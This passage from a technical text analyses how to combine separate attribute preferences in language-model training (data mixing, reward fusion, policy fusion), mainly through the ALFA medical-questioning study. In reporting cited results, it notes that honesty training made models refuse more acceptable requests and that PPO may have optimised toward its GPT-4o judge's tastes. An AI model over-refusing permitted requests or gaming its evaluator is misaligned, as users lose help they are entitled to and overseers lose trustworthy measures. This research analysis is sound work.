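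In preference tuning there is also a mathematical reason. Suppose each policy $\pi_k$ is optimal for its own attribute reward $r_k$, with the same $\beta$ and the same reference model. By the solution that DPO starts from, each policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_k/\beta)$. Raising each policy to the power of its attribute weight and multiplying the results gives

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

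The left side is a weighted geometric mean of the policies, and the right side is the optimal policy for the weighted average reward. So once the separate policies are trained, they can be combined into the best policy for any set of weights without more training. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to several penalties other than the KL divergence.

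In the headache example, suppose the candidates are question A (relevant but leading), question B (neutral but vague) and a new question C that is fairly good on both attributes. The reference model gives each question the same probability, and $\beta$ is 1. The relevance rewards for A, B and C are 3, 0 and 2, and the neutrality rewards are 0, 3 and 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance policy | 70.5% | 3.5% | 25.9% |
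| Neutrality policy | 3.5% | 70.5% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary average of the probabilities | 37.0% | 37.0% | 25.9% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to 100% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 45.2% |
| Optimal policy for the average reward | 27.4% | 27.4% | 45.2% |

An ordinary average of the probabilities is like choosing one of the two policies at random each time, and it mostly produces one-sided questions. The geometric mean favours C, which has a reasonable probability under both policies.

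Policy fusion averages parameters, not probabilities, so a further step is necessary. Write $\bar\theta$ for the averaged parameters and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the parameters. Then, for policies that are close together,

$$\sum_{k} w_k \log \pi_{\theta_k}(y\mid x) \;\approx\; \log \pi_{\bar\theta}(y\mid x) \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{k} w_k\,(\theta_k-\bar\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta_k-\bar\theta)$$

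The left side is the logarithm of the geometric mean before rescaling. The first term on the right is the fused policy, and the second is the error. Deviations from an average cancel out, so the error has no term proportional to the distance between the policies and grows roughly with the square of that distance. Fusion is therefore more reliable when the policies share a starting point and are trained only lightly, because they remain close together.

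This is an approximation, and Shi and colleagues prove that averaging parameters is not guaranteed to produce the best policy for a weighted reward, whatever the averaging weights. Their method, multi-objective decoding, avoids the problem by combining the policies' probabilities for each next token, much as the multi-head model combines its token scores. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, it achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging. But every policy has to stay in memory and run for every token.

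Averaging can fail badly when the models are far apart. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on code. As they increased the code model's share of the average, the score on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no average matched both specialists. When they merged a model trained to reason at length with one trained to answer directly, the merged model could no longer switch between the two styles on request.

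Kim and colleagues' remedy is to train each copy on a mixture, such as 70% mathematics and 30% code for one and the reverse for the other. This keeps the copies more similar, and their averages did well on both tests across a wide range of weightings. The copies were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, so the remedy is untested for DPO and PPO. Clarity and focus in medical questions are much more alike than mathematics and code, so ALFA's policies are less likely to have diverged as much.

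### ALFA's comparison

Li and colleagues compared data mixing and policy fusion under both DPO and PPO, and reward fusion under PPO only. They lacked the computing power to run PPO on the 8-billion-parameter model under the same settings.

| Training | Model size | Win-rate | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 billion | 50.00% | 73.51% |
| None | 8 billion | 50.00% | 72.52% |
| DPO, data mixing | 3 billion | 68.55% | 85.01% |
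| DPO, policy fusion | 3 billion | 64.97% | 87.75% |
| DPO, data mixing | 8 billion | 68.23% | 88.74% |
| DPO, policy fusion | 8 billion | 65.13% | 88.08% |
| PPO, data mixing | 3 billion | 97.34% | 84.77% |
| PPO, reward fusion | 3 billion | 97.98% | 84.44% |
| PPO, policy fusion | 3 billion | 64.84% | 86.75% |

For the smaller model, policy fusion had the lowest win-rates but the highest diagnostic accuracy. PPO with data mixing or reward fusion won nearly every comparison, but the diagnoses that followed were slightly less accurate. For the larger model, data mixing gave both the higher win-rate and the higher accuracy.

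Accuracy depends much less on where the attributes are combined than on whether the model has any of this training. Every method raised the smaller model's accuracy by at least 10.9 points, while the best and worst methods differed by 3.3 points.

Medical workers also preferred the questions from reward fusion, so the very high win-rates are not only a quirk of the GPT-4o judge. They ranked questions for 100 patient posts, seeing five of six versions each time. Reward fusion had a win-rate of 86.3% in their rankings, compared with 59.4% for policy fusion with DPO, a smaller lead than with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the judge's win-rates and the experts', but it covers only a handful of model versions, and one scored far above the rest, which by itself produces a high correlation.

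### Does keeping the attributes separate help?

Li and colleagues conclude that keeping the attributes more separate improves diagnostic accuracy. Policy fusion keeps them apart the longest, and it was the most accurate method for the smaller model under both DPO and PPO. Reward fusion also keeps them apart longer than data mixing does, but it answered one fewer of the 302 questions correctly. With the larger model, policy fusion answered two fewer correctly than data mixing. If separation were the main cause of higher accuracy, the fusion method should have beaten data mixing in both comparisons.

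Another explanation is that averaging makes the update smaller. ALFA's DPO runs made one pass through the data with 256 pairs per step. The pooled run therefore took about 270 steps, while each single-attribute run took between 40 and 49. If the gradients stayed roughly constant during training, the changes from separate runs would simply add up in the pooled run:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{pooled}} \approx \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_{k=1}^{6}\delta_k, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{fused}} = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\delta_k$$

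Both policies would then move in the same direction, but the fused one would move only a sixth as far. In practice the difference is probably smaller, because DPO's gradients shrink as margins grow. Fusing dilutes the margins in the same way. If the clarity policy has a margin of 1.2 on a pair and the other five have a margin of zero, the fused policy's margin is about 0.2.

The win-rates fit this explanation. PPO reached 97.34% with data mixing but only 64.84% with policy fusion, almost the same as DPO's 64.97%. Averaging seems to have removed nearly all of PPO's advantage with the judge. Policy fusion may have been more accurate simply because it stopped earlier, before the policy was optimized too far toward the preferences in the training pairs.

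However, a smaller update can't be the full explanation. The model trained on coarse labels also had a short run, with only 12,939 pairs, or about 51 steps. Its win-rate was close to policy fusion's, but its accuracy was lower. Two experiments that ALFA doesn't include would separate the explanations better. One is to stop the pooled run after about 45 steps. The other is to multiply the averaged change by a number larger than one, which requires no training.

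PPO may also have learned to produce questions that GPT-4o rates highly more than questions that help the diagnosis. GPT-4o both filtered the preference pairs and judged the final comparisons. Because PPO trains on new questions generated by the policy, it can optimize for GPT-4o's ratings much further than DPO can. In one of the study's examples, a man wakes up drenched in sweat. The reward-fusion policy asks him to describe the sensation, offers a choice between intense heat and mild warmth, and then asks which parts of his body are affected. The medical workers ranked this response best. It is thorough but combines three questions, although the focus attribute is meant to reward aiming at a single gap. The simulated patient may also be unable to answer some of it.

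Policy fusion's lead over data mixing for the smaller model could also be due to chance. The lead is about eight questions out of 302 with DPO and six with PPO. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference between two accuracies near 86% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, or eight to nine questions. The standard error is probably lower because both models answer the same questions, but leads of this size could still disappear if the experiment were repeated. The difference in win-rate between PPO with and without policy fusion is more than 30 points, which is far too large to disappear in a repeat.

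ALFA therefore gives good evidence that policy fusion produces a milder policy than training on everything at once, but only weak evidence that separating the attributes makes the policy's questions more useful.

### Mixing and merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Li and colleagues cite another comparison in support of separation. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used DPO on two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups, according to whether the labels concerned helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination. They then either trained one model on the mixed data or trained one model per group and merged the five.

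The table shows the average gain, which is the mean of the percentage changes from the starting model on the three qualities.

| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on a single group | +9.68% | +0.39% |
| Mixing, with proportions set by simple rules | +3.85% | +0.18% |
| Mixing, with pairs chosen by a reward model | +7.68% | +1.21% |
| Mixing, with conflicting data filtered out | +10.16% | +1.53% |
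| Merging, weight average | +7.39% | +0.04% |
| Merging, rewarded soup | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| Merging, RESM | +14.97% | +3.36% |

The weight average and the rewarded soup are both plain averages of parameters, but they set the proportions differently. On Llama 3, both clearly beat simple mixing. On Mistral, none of the three changed the overall result by more than 0.2%, and simple mixing was slightly ahead. Mixing with a filter for conflicting data beat plain averaging on both models, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that removing conflicted pairs improves pooled DPO.

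Plain averaging also failed to beat the best single model. On Llama 3, the model trained only on the data labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness together gained 9.68%, slightly more than the rewarded soup of all five models.

RESM, Yang and colleagues' method, did best on both. It treats the change in each layer as a matrix and breaks it down into separate directions. It keeps the strongest directions from each model, adjusts them so that those from different models overlap less, and adds them together. Several other elaborate methods also beat both plain averages on Llama 3, but some did worse. One, TIES, which drops small changes and resolves disagreements in sign, gained only 0.49%. Because results vary so much between merging methods, RESM's success is little evidence of how well a plain average like ALFA's works.

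On Llama 3, the rewarded soup appears to balance the three qualities better mostly because it refuses fewer acceptable requests. It improved helpfulness by 1.9%, honesty by 7.6% and harmlessness by 19.3%. The harmlessness figure averages a test of safe responses, where the score fell from 91.2 to 90.9, and a test of over-refusal, where it rose from 27.0 to 50.1 (higher is better). Mistral already scored 74.7 on the over-refusal test, so it had much less room to improve.

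The qualities also conflicted more on Mistral. Training it for honesty alone lowered harmlessness by 5.2%, and training it for harmlessness alone lowered honesty by 5.1%. A plain average of two such models falls between them, so we can't expect it to improve both qualities.

### Giving the attribute weights to the model

A developer who wants many balances between attributes can train a single policy that takes the attribute weights in its prompt, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. In MO-ODPO, one of the DPO variants in the earlier safety comparison, the policy generates two responses, and each attribute's reward model determines which is better on that attribute. Each attribute's DPO loss then counts in proportion to its weight in the prompt. Because the weights are drawn at random each time, the policy should learn to adapt its responses to them.

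Typically, the model fails by adapting too little to the requested weights. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that MO-ODPO's responses to different weights had heavily overlapping rewards. Their version, MI-EPO, adds a second loss that makes a response less likely under a different set of randomly drawn weights. The table compares the methods on two tasks. "Match" measures how well the rewards line up with the requested weights (higher is better). "Spread" measures how much the rewards vary when the weights stay the same (lower is better).

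| Method | Match, two attributes | Spread, two attributes | Match, three attributes | Spread, three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| MO-ODPO | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| MI-EPO | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

With three attributes, parameter averaging gave the steadiest results but matched the requested weights least closely. Xie and colleagues suggest the results were steady because each set of weights produces a fixed model, which doesn't have to interpret numbers in a prompt. They attribute the poor match to the limits of a linear average. These scores all come from reward models, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference.

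### Choosing where to combine

For a fixed balance of attributes, pooled DPO is the simplest option, and it gave ALFA's highest accuracy with the larger model. It is a poor choice if many labels conflict and the developer can't filter them. PPO with reward fusion makes more sense when the goal is the quality of individual responses and the developer can accept the extra computation.

Policy fusion is most useful when the balance between attributes may change. Adding an attribute takes one more training run, and removing one only requires averaging the remaining models again. The developer can also test many sets of attribute weights without more training. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) automates this search by using the results so far to choose the next average to test. In 11 of 12 settings, it found a better range of trade-offs than random search.

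The table compares the options for $K$ attributes. "In use" refers to the finished system, after training.

| Option | Training runs | Models in memory | Changing the attribute weights | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixing with DPO | 1 policy | 2 in training, 1 in use | Train again | Conflicting labels cancel out or teach a poor compromise |
| Reward summing with PPO | $K$ reward models, 1 policy | $K+3$ in training, 1 in use | Run PPO again | The attribute with the widest range of scores dominates |
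| Reward fusion with PPO | $K$ reward models, 1 policy | 4 in training, 1 in use | Average again, then run PPO again | The policy learns what the judge likes, with little benefit to the task |
| Policy fusion with DPO | $K$ policies | 2 in each run, 1 in use | Average again | Averaging dilutes each attribute, or the policies are too far apart to merge |
| Combining policies token by token | $K$ policies | 2 in each DPO run, $K$ in use | Change at any time | Memory and computing costs grow with every attribute |
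| One output head per attribute | 1 policy with $K$ heads | 2 in training, slightly more than 1 in use | Change at any time | The heads barely specialise |
| Attribute weights in the prompt | 1 policy, plus $K$ reward models | $K+2$ in training, 1 in use | Change the prompt | Responses hardly vary with the weights |

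## Measuring what each attribute does to the model

Unlike a dataset with one overall label, separate attribute datasets let a developer test which attributes improved the model. The developer can leave out one attribute's pairs or change its weight, train again and compare the results.

| Test | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one attribute out | What the attribute adds when the others are present | It shows little if another attribute teaches the same thing |
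| Train on one attribute alone | Everything its pairs teach, including side effects on other attributes | It misses effects that depend on other attributes |
| Train on a group | Whether attributes overlap or reinforce each other | It doesn't show which member of the group matters |
| Vary the weights | How much of one quality the model gives up for another | The pattern may not continue beyond the weights tested |

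The first two tests can disagree. Let $v(S)$ be the score of a model trained on the set of attributes $S$, let $N$ be the full set, and let $v(\varnothing)$ be the score before training. The effect of attribute $k$ is then

$$\text{left out: } v(N)-v(N\setminus\{k\}) \qquad\qquad \text{alone: } v(\{k\})-v(\varnothing)$$

If the effects of the attributes added up, using one attribute alone would raise accuracy by as much as leaving it out would lower it. But suppose clarity and answerability overlap, so that each raises accuracy by 6 points alone and the two together raise it by 7. Leaving out either one would then lower accuracy by only 1 point, so both would look nearly useless, although leaving out both would lower it by 7.

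### Removing attributes in ALFA

Li and colleagues left out each attribute in turn and tested two groups of three attributes. They used the 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and policy fusion. The last two columns show their accuracy figures converted into numbers of questions.

| Attributes | Win-rate | Diagnostic accuracy | Correct out of 302 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 64.97% | 87.75% | 265 | |
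| Without clarity | 62.74% | 85.10% | 257 | −8 |
| Without focus | 63.95% | 84.44% | 255 | −10 |
| Without diagnostic relevance | 63.39% | 84.44% | 255 | −10 |
| Without answerability | 64.60% | 84.11% | 254 | −11 |
| Without medical accuracy | 63.95% | 84.11% | 254 | −11 |
| Without avoiding diagnostic bias | 62.58% | 81.79% | 247 | −18 |
| Three general attributes only | 62.90% | 81.79% | 247 | −18 |
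| Three clinical attributes only | 66.05% | 86.09% | 260 | −5 |
| None (untrained model) | 50.00% | 73.51% | 222 | −43 |

Removing "avoiding diagnostic bias" lowered the score the most. Li and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training to counteract cognitive biases. Neutral questions may also work better in this simulator, because a leading question asks the patient system to confirm or deny one idea, while a neutral one can bring out anything relevant in the record. The general-group model also lacks this attribute and has the same low score, but this isn't independent evidence of the attribute's effect, because the two models share three policies.

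The two groups also ask questions in different styles. In Li and colleagues' example, the model trained on the general attributes (clarity, focus and answerability) asks a clear, focused question, but one that is less relevant and suggests a diagnosis by mentioning "mono", or glandular fever. The clinical model sounds more professional but uses medical terms that a patient may not understand. Each model is weak on the attributes missing from its training, as expected if training on each dataset improves the attribute it is named after.

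The ranking of the individual attributes is less convincing. Clarity has the second-largest effect on win-rate but the smallest on accuracy. Apart from ties, the accuracy losses also increase with the number of pairs in each dataset, from clarity with the fewest to avoiding diagnostic bias with the most. The datasets differ in size by less than a fifth, so size alone probably doesn't explain the ranking. But the datasets are larger where GPT-4o confirmed more of the rewrites, so the test may partly measure how well the rewriting worked for each attribute.

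### Do the effects add up?

The six losses total 68 questions, but training on all six attributes gained only 43. This may mean that the attributes reinforce each other, but it could also come from a lucky score for the full model, which would exaggerate every loss because all six are measured against it. If the full model had scored 260 instead of 265, the losses would total 38 questions and the gain would also be 38.

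The general and clinical attributes appear to overlap. Training on the general ones gained 25 questions over the untrained model, and training on the clinical ones gained 38. These gains add up to 63, but training on all six attributes together gained only 43.

Oddly, the model trained on only the three clinical attributes beat every model trained on five. Three of the five-attribute models combine the clinical attributes with two general ones, and they scored between 254 and 257. Adding any two general attributes to the clinical three therefore seems to lower the score by three to six questions, and adding the last one then raises it by eight to eleven. It is hard to see why adding two general attributes would lower the score if adding all three raises it.

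Averaging may explain part of the result, and the rest may be noise. If Li and colleagues weighted the policies equally, each clinical policy makes up a third of the clinical model but only a sixth of the full one. If the six policies had moved equally far from the starting model in unrelated directions, the average of three would lie about 41% further from it than the average of six. The group test therefore changes the strength of the training as well as its content.

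### How large a gap must be

When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in their scores. If there are $D$ of these and the models are equally good, the difference in the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D}$. For a single planned comparison to be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must exceed $1.96\sqrt{D}$. Testing six attributes gives six chances of a false positive, and the Bonferroni correction for this raises the threshold to about $2.64\sqrt{D}$.

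| Questions only one model gets right | Gap needed, one comparison | Gap needed, six comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| 40 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
| 60 | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| 80 | 17.5 | 23.6 |

Li and colleagues published the totals but not $D$. For the full model and the one without bias training, $D$ would be about 79 if their errors were unrelated, but it is probably lower because some questions are hard for both. The 18-question loss passes the single-comparison test at any $D$ up to 79, but it passes the stricter test only if $D$ is 46 or less. The eight-question loss for clarity would pass the single-comparison test only if $D$ were 16 or less. So there is fair evidence that bias training matters to diagnostic accuracy, but little basis for ranking the other five attributes.

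These thresholds account only for chance differences in which questions are in the test. ALFA's simulator used a temperature of 0.6, which makes the models' word choice partly random, so the same model could get a different score on a second run. Training results can also vary with the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the data. Li and colleagues report only one result per model.

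*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses "noise floor" to mean the spread between training runs that differ only in their seed. When the researchers retrained one recipe with different seeds, this spread was roughly twice as large as the error bar that studies usually quote.

Preference training can have the same problem. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two runs of KTO, a relative of DPO, with the same starting model and preference data. On one set of 200 questions, they scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers. Most of the losses in ALFA's table, which come from a 302-question test, are smaller than that. Averaging can also hide this noise. Two runs of another method, SimPO, both scored 57.2% overall but differed by two points on those 200 questions.

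Some projects are less noisy. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the standard deviation across three DPO runs was only 0.3 to 0.5 points. By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small Llama model whose harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Random word choice added to the training noise in that study, as it could in ALFA. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise in their own set-up.

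### Removing rewards and changing their weights

Wu and colleagues removed each of the three rewards in turn from their question-answering experiment. They averaged three runs for each result, and their effects are much larger. In the table, relevance is the share of sentence parts that the relevance model classifies as error-free, and factuality is the corresponding share of whole sentences. Completeness is an average reward score, which can be negative. Rouge measures overlap with a human-written answer.

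| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.69 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.76 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.31 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.08 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.92 |

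Without the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of text from the source passages, and its answers were close to the maximum length of 200. One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. The model's answer described the accident and the salvage operation and then gave the total cost of the disaster twice.

Without the factuality reward, answers became short and direct but contained many invented facts. For the same question, the model said that raising the ship cost about $2 billion. In the passage, that figure is the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

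Each score fell when its reward was removed, as expected, because the same reward models were used for training and scoring. The effects on the other scores are more informative. Removing the relevance reward nearly tripled the completeness score, and removing the factuality reward produced the highest relevance score. Rouge, the only quality measure in the table that the model wasn't trained on, was highest with all three rewards.

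Relevance and completeness compete because relevance corresponds to precision, the share of the answer that is needed, and completeness corresponds to recall, the share of the needed information that the answer includes. Adding background can only help recall, but it may lower precision. Background is also hard for the relevance model to judge. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes, and all of them involved additional information rather than the direct answer.

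A small change in the relevance weight can determine whether including background information raises or lowers the total reward. If the policy copies a true sentence from a passage and the relevance model marks both halves as irrelevant, the sentence gains 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice. Ignoring completeness and the KL penalty, the total is −0.3 with a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 with a weight of 0.3, and +0.1 with a weight of 0.2. Without the factuality reward, nothing offsets the penalty, which fits the short answers in that experiment.

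Wu and colleagues tried these three values for the relevance weight and kept the other two weights fixed. These results come from the test set, but the removal experiments used development questions, so the two tables aren't exactly comparable.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.92 |
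| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.63 |

As the relevance weight falls, answers get longer, more complete and more factual, but removing relevance altogether lowered factuality from 0.825 to 0.771 on the development questions. A developer who had tested only small changes in the weight would have expected factuality to rise.

Length also affects the factuality score directly. Wu and colleagues report that more than 80% of the factual errors people marked were in direct answers, not background. An answer with one false sentence and one true one scores 50%. If the policy copies two more true sentences from the passage, the score rises to 75%, but the reader still gets the wrong answer. Such padding may account for some of the gain in factuality at lower relevance weights.

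*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) later found a similar trade-off. A model trained on factuality and relevance rewards made more precise claims than the base model, and a judge preferred it to the base model in 54.4% of comparisons. A model trained with a high weight on a reward for detail made 88% more factual claims than the base model, and its precision was 22 points higher, but the judge preferred it in only 45.7% of comparisons.

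Rewards can also make answers too short. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) reports that training on accuracy alone made a model's answers shorter and often incomplete, until the researchers added a length penalty to discourage this.

### Training on one attribute at a time

Before merging their models, Yang and colleagues tested each one separately, which shows how training for one quality affects the others. The table also splits harmlessness into its two tests: whether the model responds safely to dangerous requests, and whether it is willing to answer acceptable requests that only look dangerous. Higher scores are better in every column.

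| Model and training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe responses | Acceptable requests answered | Harmlessness (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before DPO | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3, helpfulness | 59.6 | 55.0 | 89.8 | 42.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, honesty | 59.0 | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3, harmlessness | 58.8 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 60.1 |
| Mistral, before DPO | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 76.4 |
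| Mistral, helpfulness | 42.5 | 60.6 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 77.8 |
| Mistral, honesty | 40.6 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 | 72.4 |
| Mistral, harmlessness | 41.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 77.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training benefits all three qualities, while honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. The claim about helpfulness holds only for Llama 3, because on Mistral helpfulness training lowered honesty from 62.2 to 60.6. Honesty and harmlessness training weakened each other on both models, and the effect looks stronger on Mistral.

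The honesty results are uncertain, however. The test has 500 prompts, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3 points if their errors are independent. No honesty score changed by much more than 3 points, even after honesty training. On Llama 3, harmlessness training lowered the honesty score by the equivalent of less than one prompt.

The changes in caution are much clearer. Honesty training made both models safer on dangerous requests but less willing to answer acceptable ones. The second change was larger, so the average fell, and honesty training appears to weaken harmlessness. Helpfulness training made both models slightly less safe but much more willing to answer, so the average rose. A developer who cared mainly about dangerous requests would conclude that honesty training improves harmlessness and helpfulness training slightly weakens it.

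These models also differ in more than the attribute they were trained on. The honesty pairs came from two datasets and the harmlessness pairs from another, each with its own prompts. Yang and colleagues tried several training settings for each attribute and reported only the best model, which tends to make results look better than those of a typical run. ALFA's datasets allow a cleaner comparison because all six start from the same forum questions, but Li and colleagues don't report how the six separate policies performed.

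### A procedure for reading the results

1. Retrain the full model with several seeds, and run any simulated conversations more than once. Treat differences within that spread as noise. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is a good example to follow. Its researchers used five seeds and calculated the gain from DPO within each one.
2. Keep the amount of training the same. When removing an attribute from pooled data, compare the result with a model that lost the same number of pairs at random. With policy fusion, put the reference model in place of the missing policy, so that the other five keep their original weights.
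3. Compare the models question by question, and raise the threshold if there are several attributes to test. Use enough questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.3-point loss, like most of those in ALFA, a single comparison needs about 1,400 questions if the models differ on a fifth of them.
4. Score every version on all the attributes and on the final task. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), removing a reward for correct inputs to software tools lowered one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised another. Either benchmark alone would have given the wrong impression.
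5. Report the length of the responses, and check whether the effect remains among responses of similar length. For scores that count errors per sentence, also report whether the main answer is correct.
6. Read the removal and single-attribute results together. If an attribute helps a lot alone but its removal costs little, another attribute probably teaches the same thing. If it helps little alone but its removal costs a lot, it probably works through the others. In *LiveThinking* (2025), for example, a model trained for correctness and brevity became overly cautious, and adding a reward for helpfulness raised its correctness from 87.3 to 91.5.
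7. Repeat the most striking comparison with new questions and new training runs. The largest of several noisy effects is usually an overestimate, so the 18-question loss in ALFA would probably shrink.

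## Testing the result against one overall label

Leaving out one attribute at a time shows which of the six datasets matter, but every model in those tests still learned from separate labels. To find out whether the extra labelling is worthwhile, a developer has to train another model on overall labels and compare the two. Attribute datasets usually also differ from overall ones in size and content, and either difference could by itself produce a better model.

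### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest design uses one set of response pairs, with each pair labeled once for an attribute and once overall. One model trains on the attribute labels and the other on the overall labels, so the prompts, responses and number of pairs are identical. Because pooled DPO ignores attribute names, any difference between the two models would have to come from pairs where the two labels disagree.

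This design misses one possible benefit of attributes. Someone who rewrites a question for clarity, then for focus, then for neutrality may produce examples that a request for a "better" question would never produce. Testing that benefit requires separate sets of pairs for the attributes and for the overall label. Both sets should have the same prompts, the same number of pairs and responses written by the same model, and training should run for the same number of steps on each.

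Both methods should also get the same number of tuning attempts. If a developer tries five ways of combining the attributes and reports the best, but trains the model on the overall label only once, the attribute method has five chances of a lucky score. The developer should choose each method's best attempt on development data and train each method several times with different seeds.

Finally, the comparison needs a measure that neither model learned from. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, point out that preference training for medical models that take images and text works at a much coarser level than clinical correctness. Which of two responses is clinically better usually depends on a few phrases, such as the one naming the affected side of the body. A model could therefore get better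 at ranking pairs of responses without getting those phrases right.

ALFA's comparison meets some of these conditions. Li and colleagues made the coarse dataset in the same way as the attribute datasets, except that each rewrite was better or worse overall. They trained the coarse model with DPO and compared it mainly with attribute-based training that used DPO and policy fusion.

| | Overall label | Six attributes, policy fusion |
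|---|---|---|
| Original forum questions | 4,463 | the same 4,463 |
| Pairs after filtering | 12,939 | 69,141 |
| Share of pairs that GPT-4o confirmed | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| Policies trained | 1 | 6, then averaged |
| Approximate training steps | 51 | 40 to 49 for each policy |
| Results reported for each model size | 1 | 1 |

The comparison's main weaknesses are the number of pairs, the number of policies and the lack of repeat runs. Unequal tuning of the DPO settings is a smaller concern, because Li and colleagues tried other learning rates and values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 4 and found minimal differences. Diagnostic accuracy is the more independent of the two main measures. Neither model trained on the simulator's health questions, whereas GPT-4o decided the win-rates and also checked the training pairs for both models.

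### The results

| Training | Model size | Win-rate | Diagnostic accuracy | Correct out of 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 billion | 50.00% | 73.51% | 222 |
| Overall label | 3 billion | 65.89% | 83.77% | 253 |
| Six attributes | 3 billion | 64.97% | 87.75% | 265 |
| None | 8 billion | 50.00% | 72.52% | 219 |
| Overall label | 8 billion | 66.05% | 85.76% | 259 |
| Six attributes | 8 billion | 65.13% | 88.08% | 266 |

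Training on separate attributes led to more correct answers than training on one overall label, 12 more with the smaller model and 7 more with the larger one. The models trained on the overall label, called coarse models, had win-rates 0.92 points higher at both sizes. Medical workers gave the two smaller models the same win-rate, 59.4%, although the coarse model is slightly ahead in an appendix to the study. These results are from the study's first version, dated February 2025. COLM, a conference on language models, accepted the study later that year.

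Li and colleagues conclude that structured attributes guide the model's reasoning and give "substantially better downstream performance". They also argue that the coarse model generates more superficial questions. In their example, a patient wonders whether four large injections of vitamin D are too much. The coarse model generates "Are you getting it checked again in 8 weeks?" The attribute model generates "Was this the only issue that was found?", which they interpret as an attempt to rule out other causes of concern.

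The example is weak evidence. It is sensible to ask about a follow-up test, and the attribute model's question is vague about what counts as an issue, although focus was one of its training attributes. One example also can't show how often either model asks superficial questions.

Neither GPT-4o's judgments nor the medical workers' showed that separate labels produced better questions. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because two questions can look equally good while one draws out a more useful answer, and only the simulator would reveal that difference. The case for separate labels in ALFA therefore depends on the gaps of 12 and 7 correct answers.

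### Whether the gaps could be due to chance

Suppose two models answer different sets of $n$ questions and have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. The difference between their accuracies has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

| Model size | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4.0 points | 2.8 points | 1.40 | −1.6 to +9.5 points |
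| 8 billion | 2.3 points | 2.7 points | 0.85 | −3.1 to +7.7 points |

A difference usually must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as statistically significant. By this calculation, two equally good models would differ by at least as much as the smaller pair about 16% of the time, and by at least as much as the larger pair about 40% of the time.

However, ALFA's models answered the same questions, so this calculation probably overstates the uncertainty. A paired test, such as McNemar's test, avoids this by counting only the questions that just one of the two models gets right.

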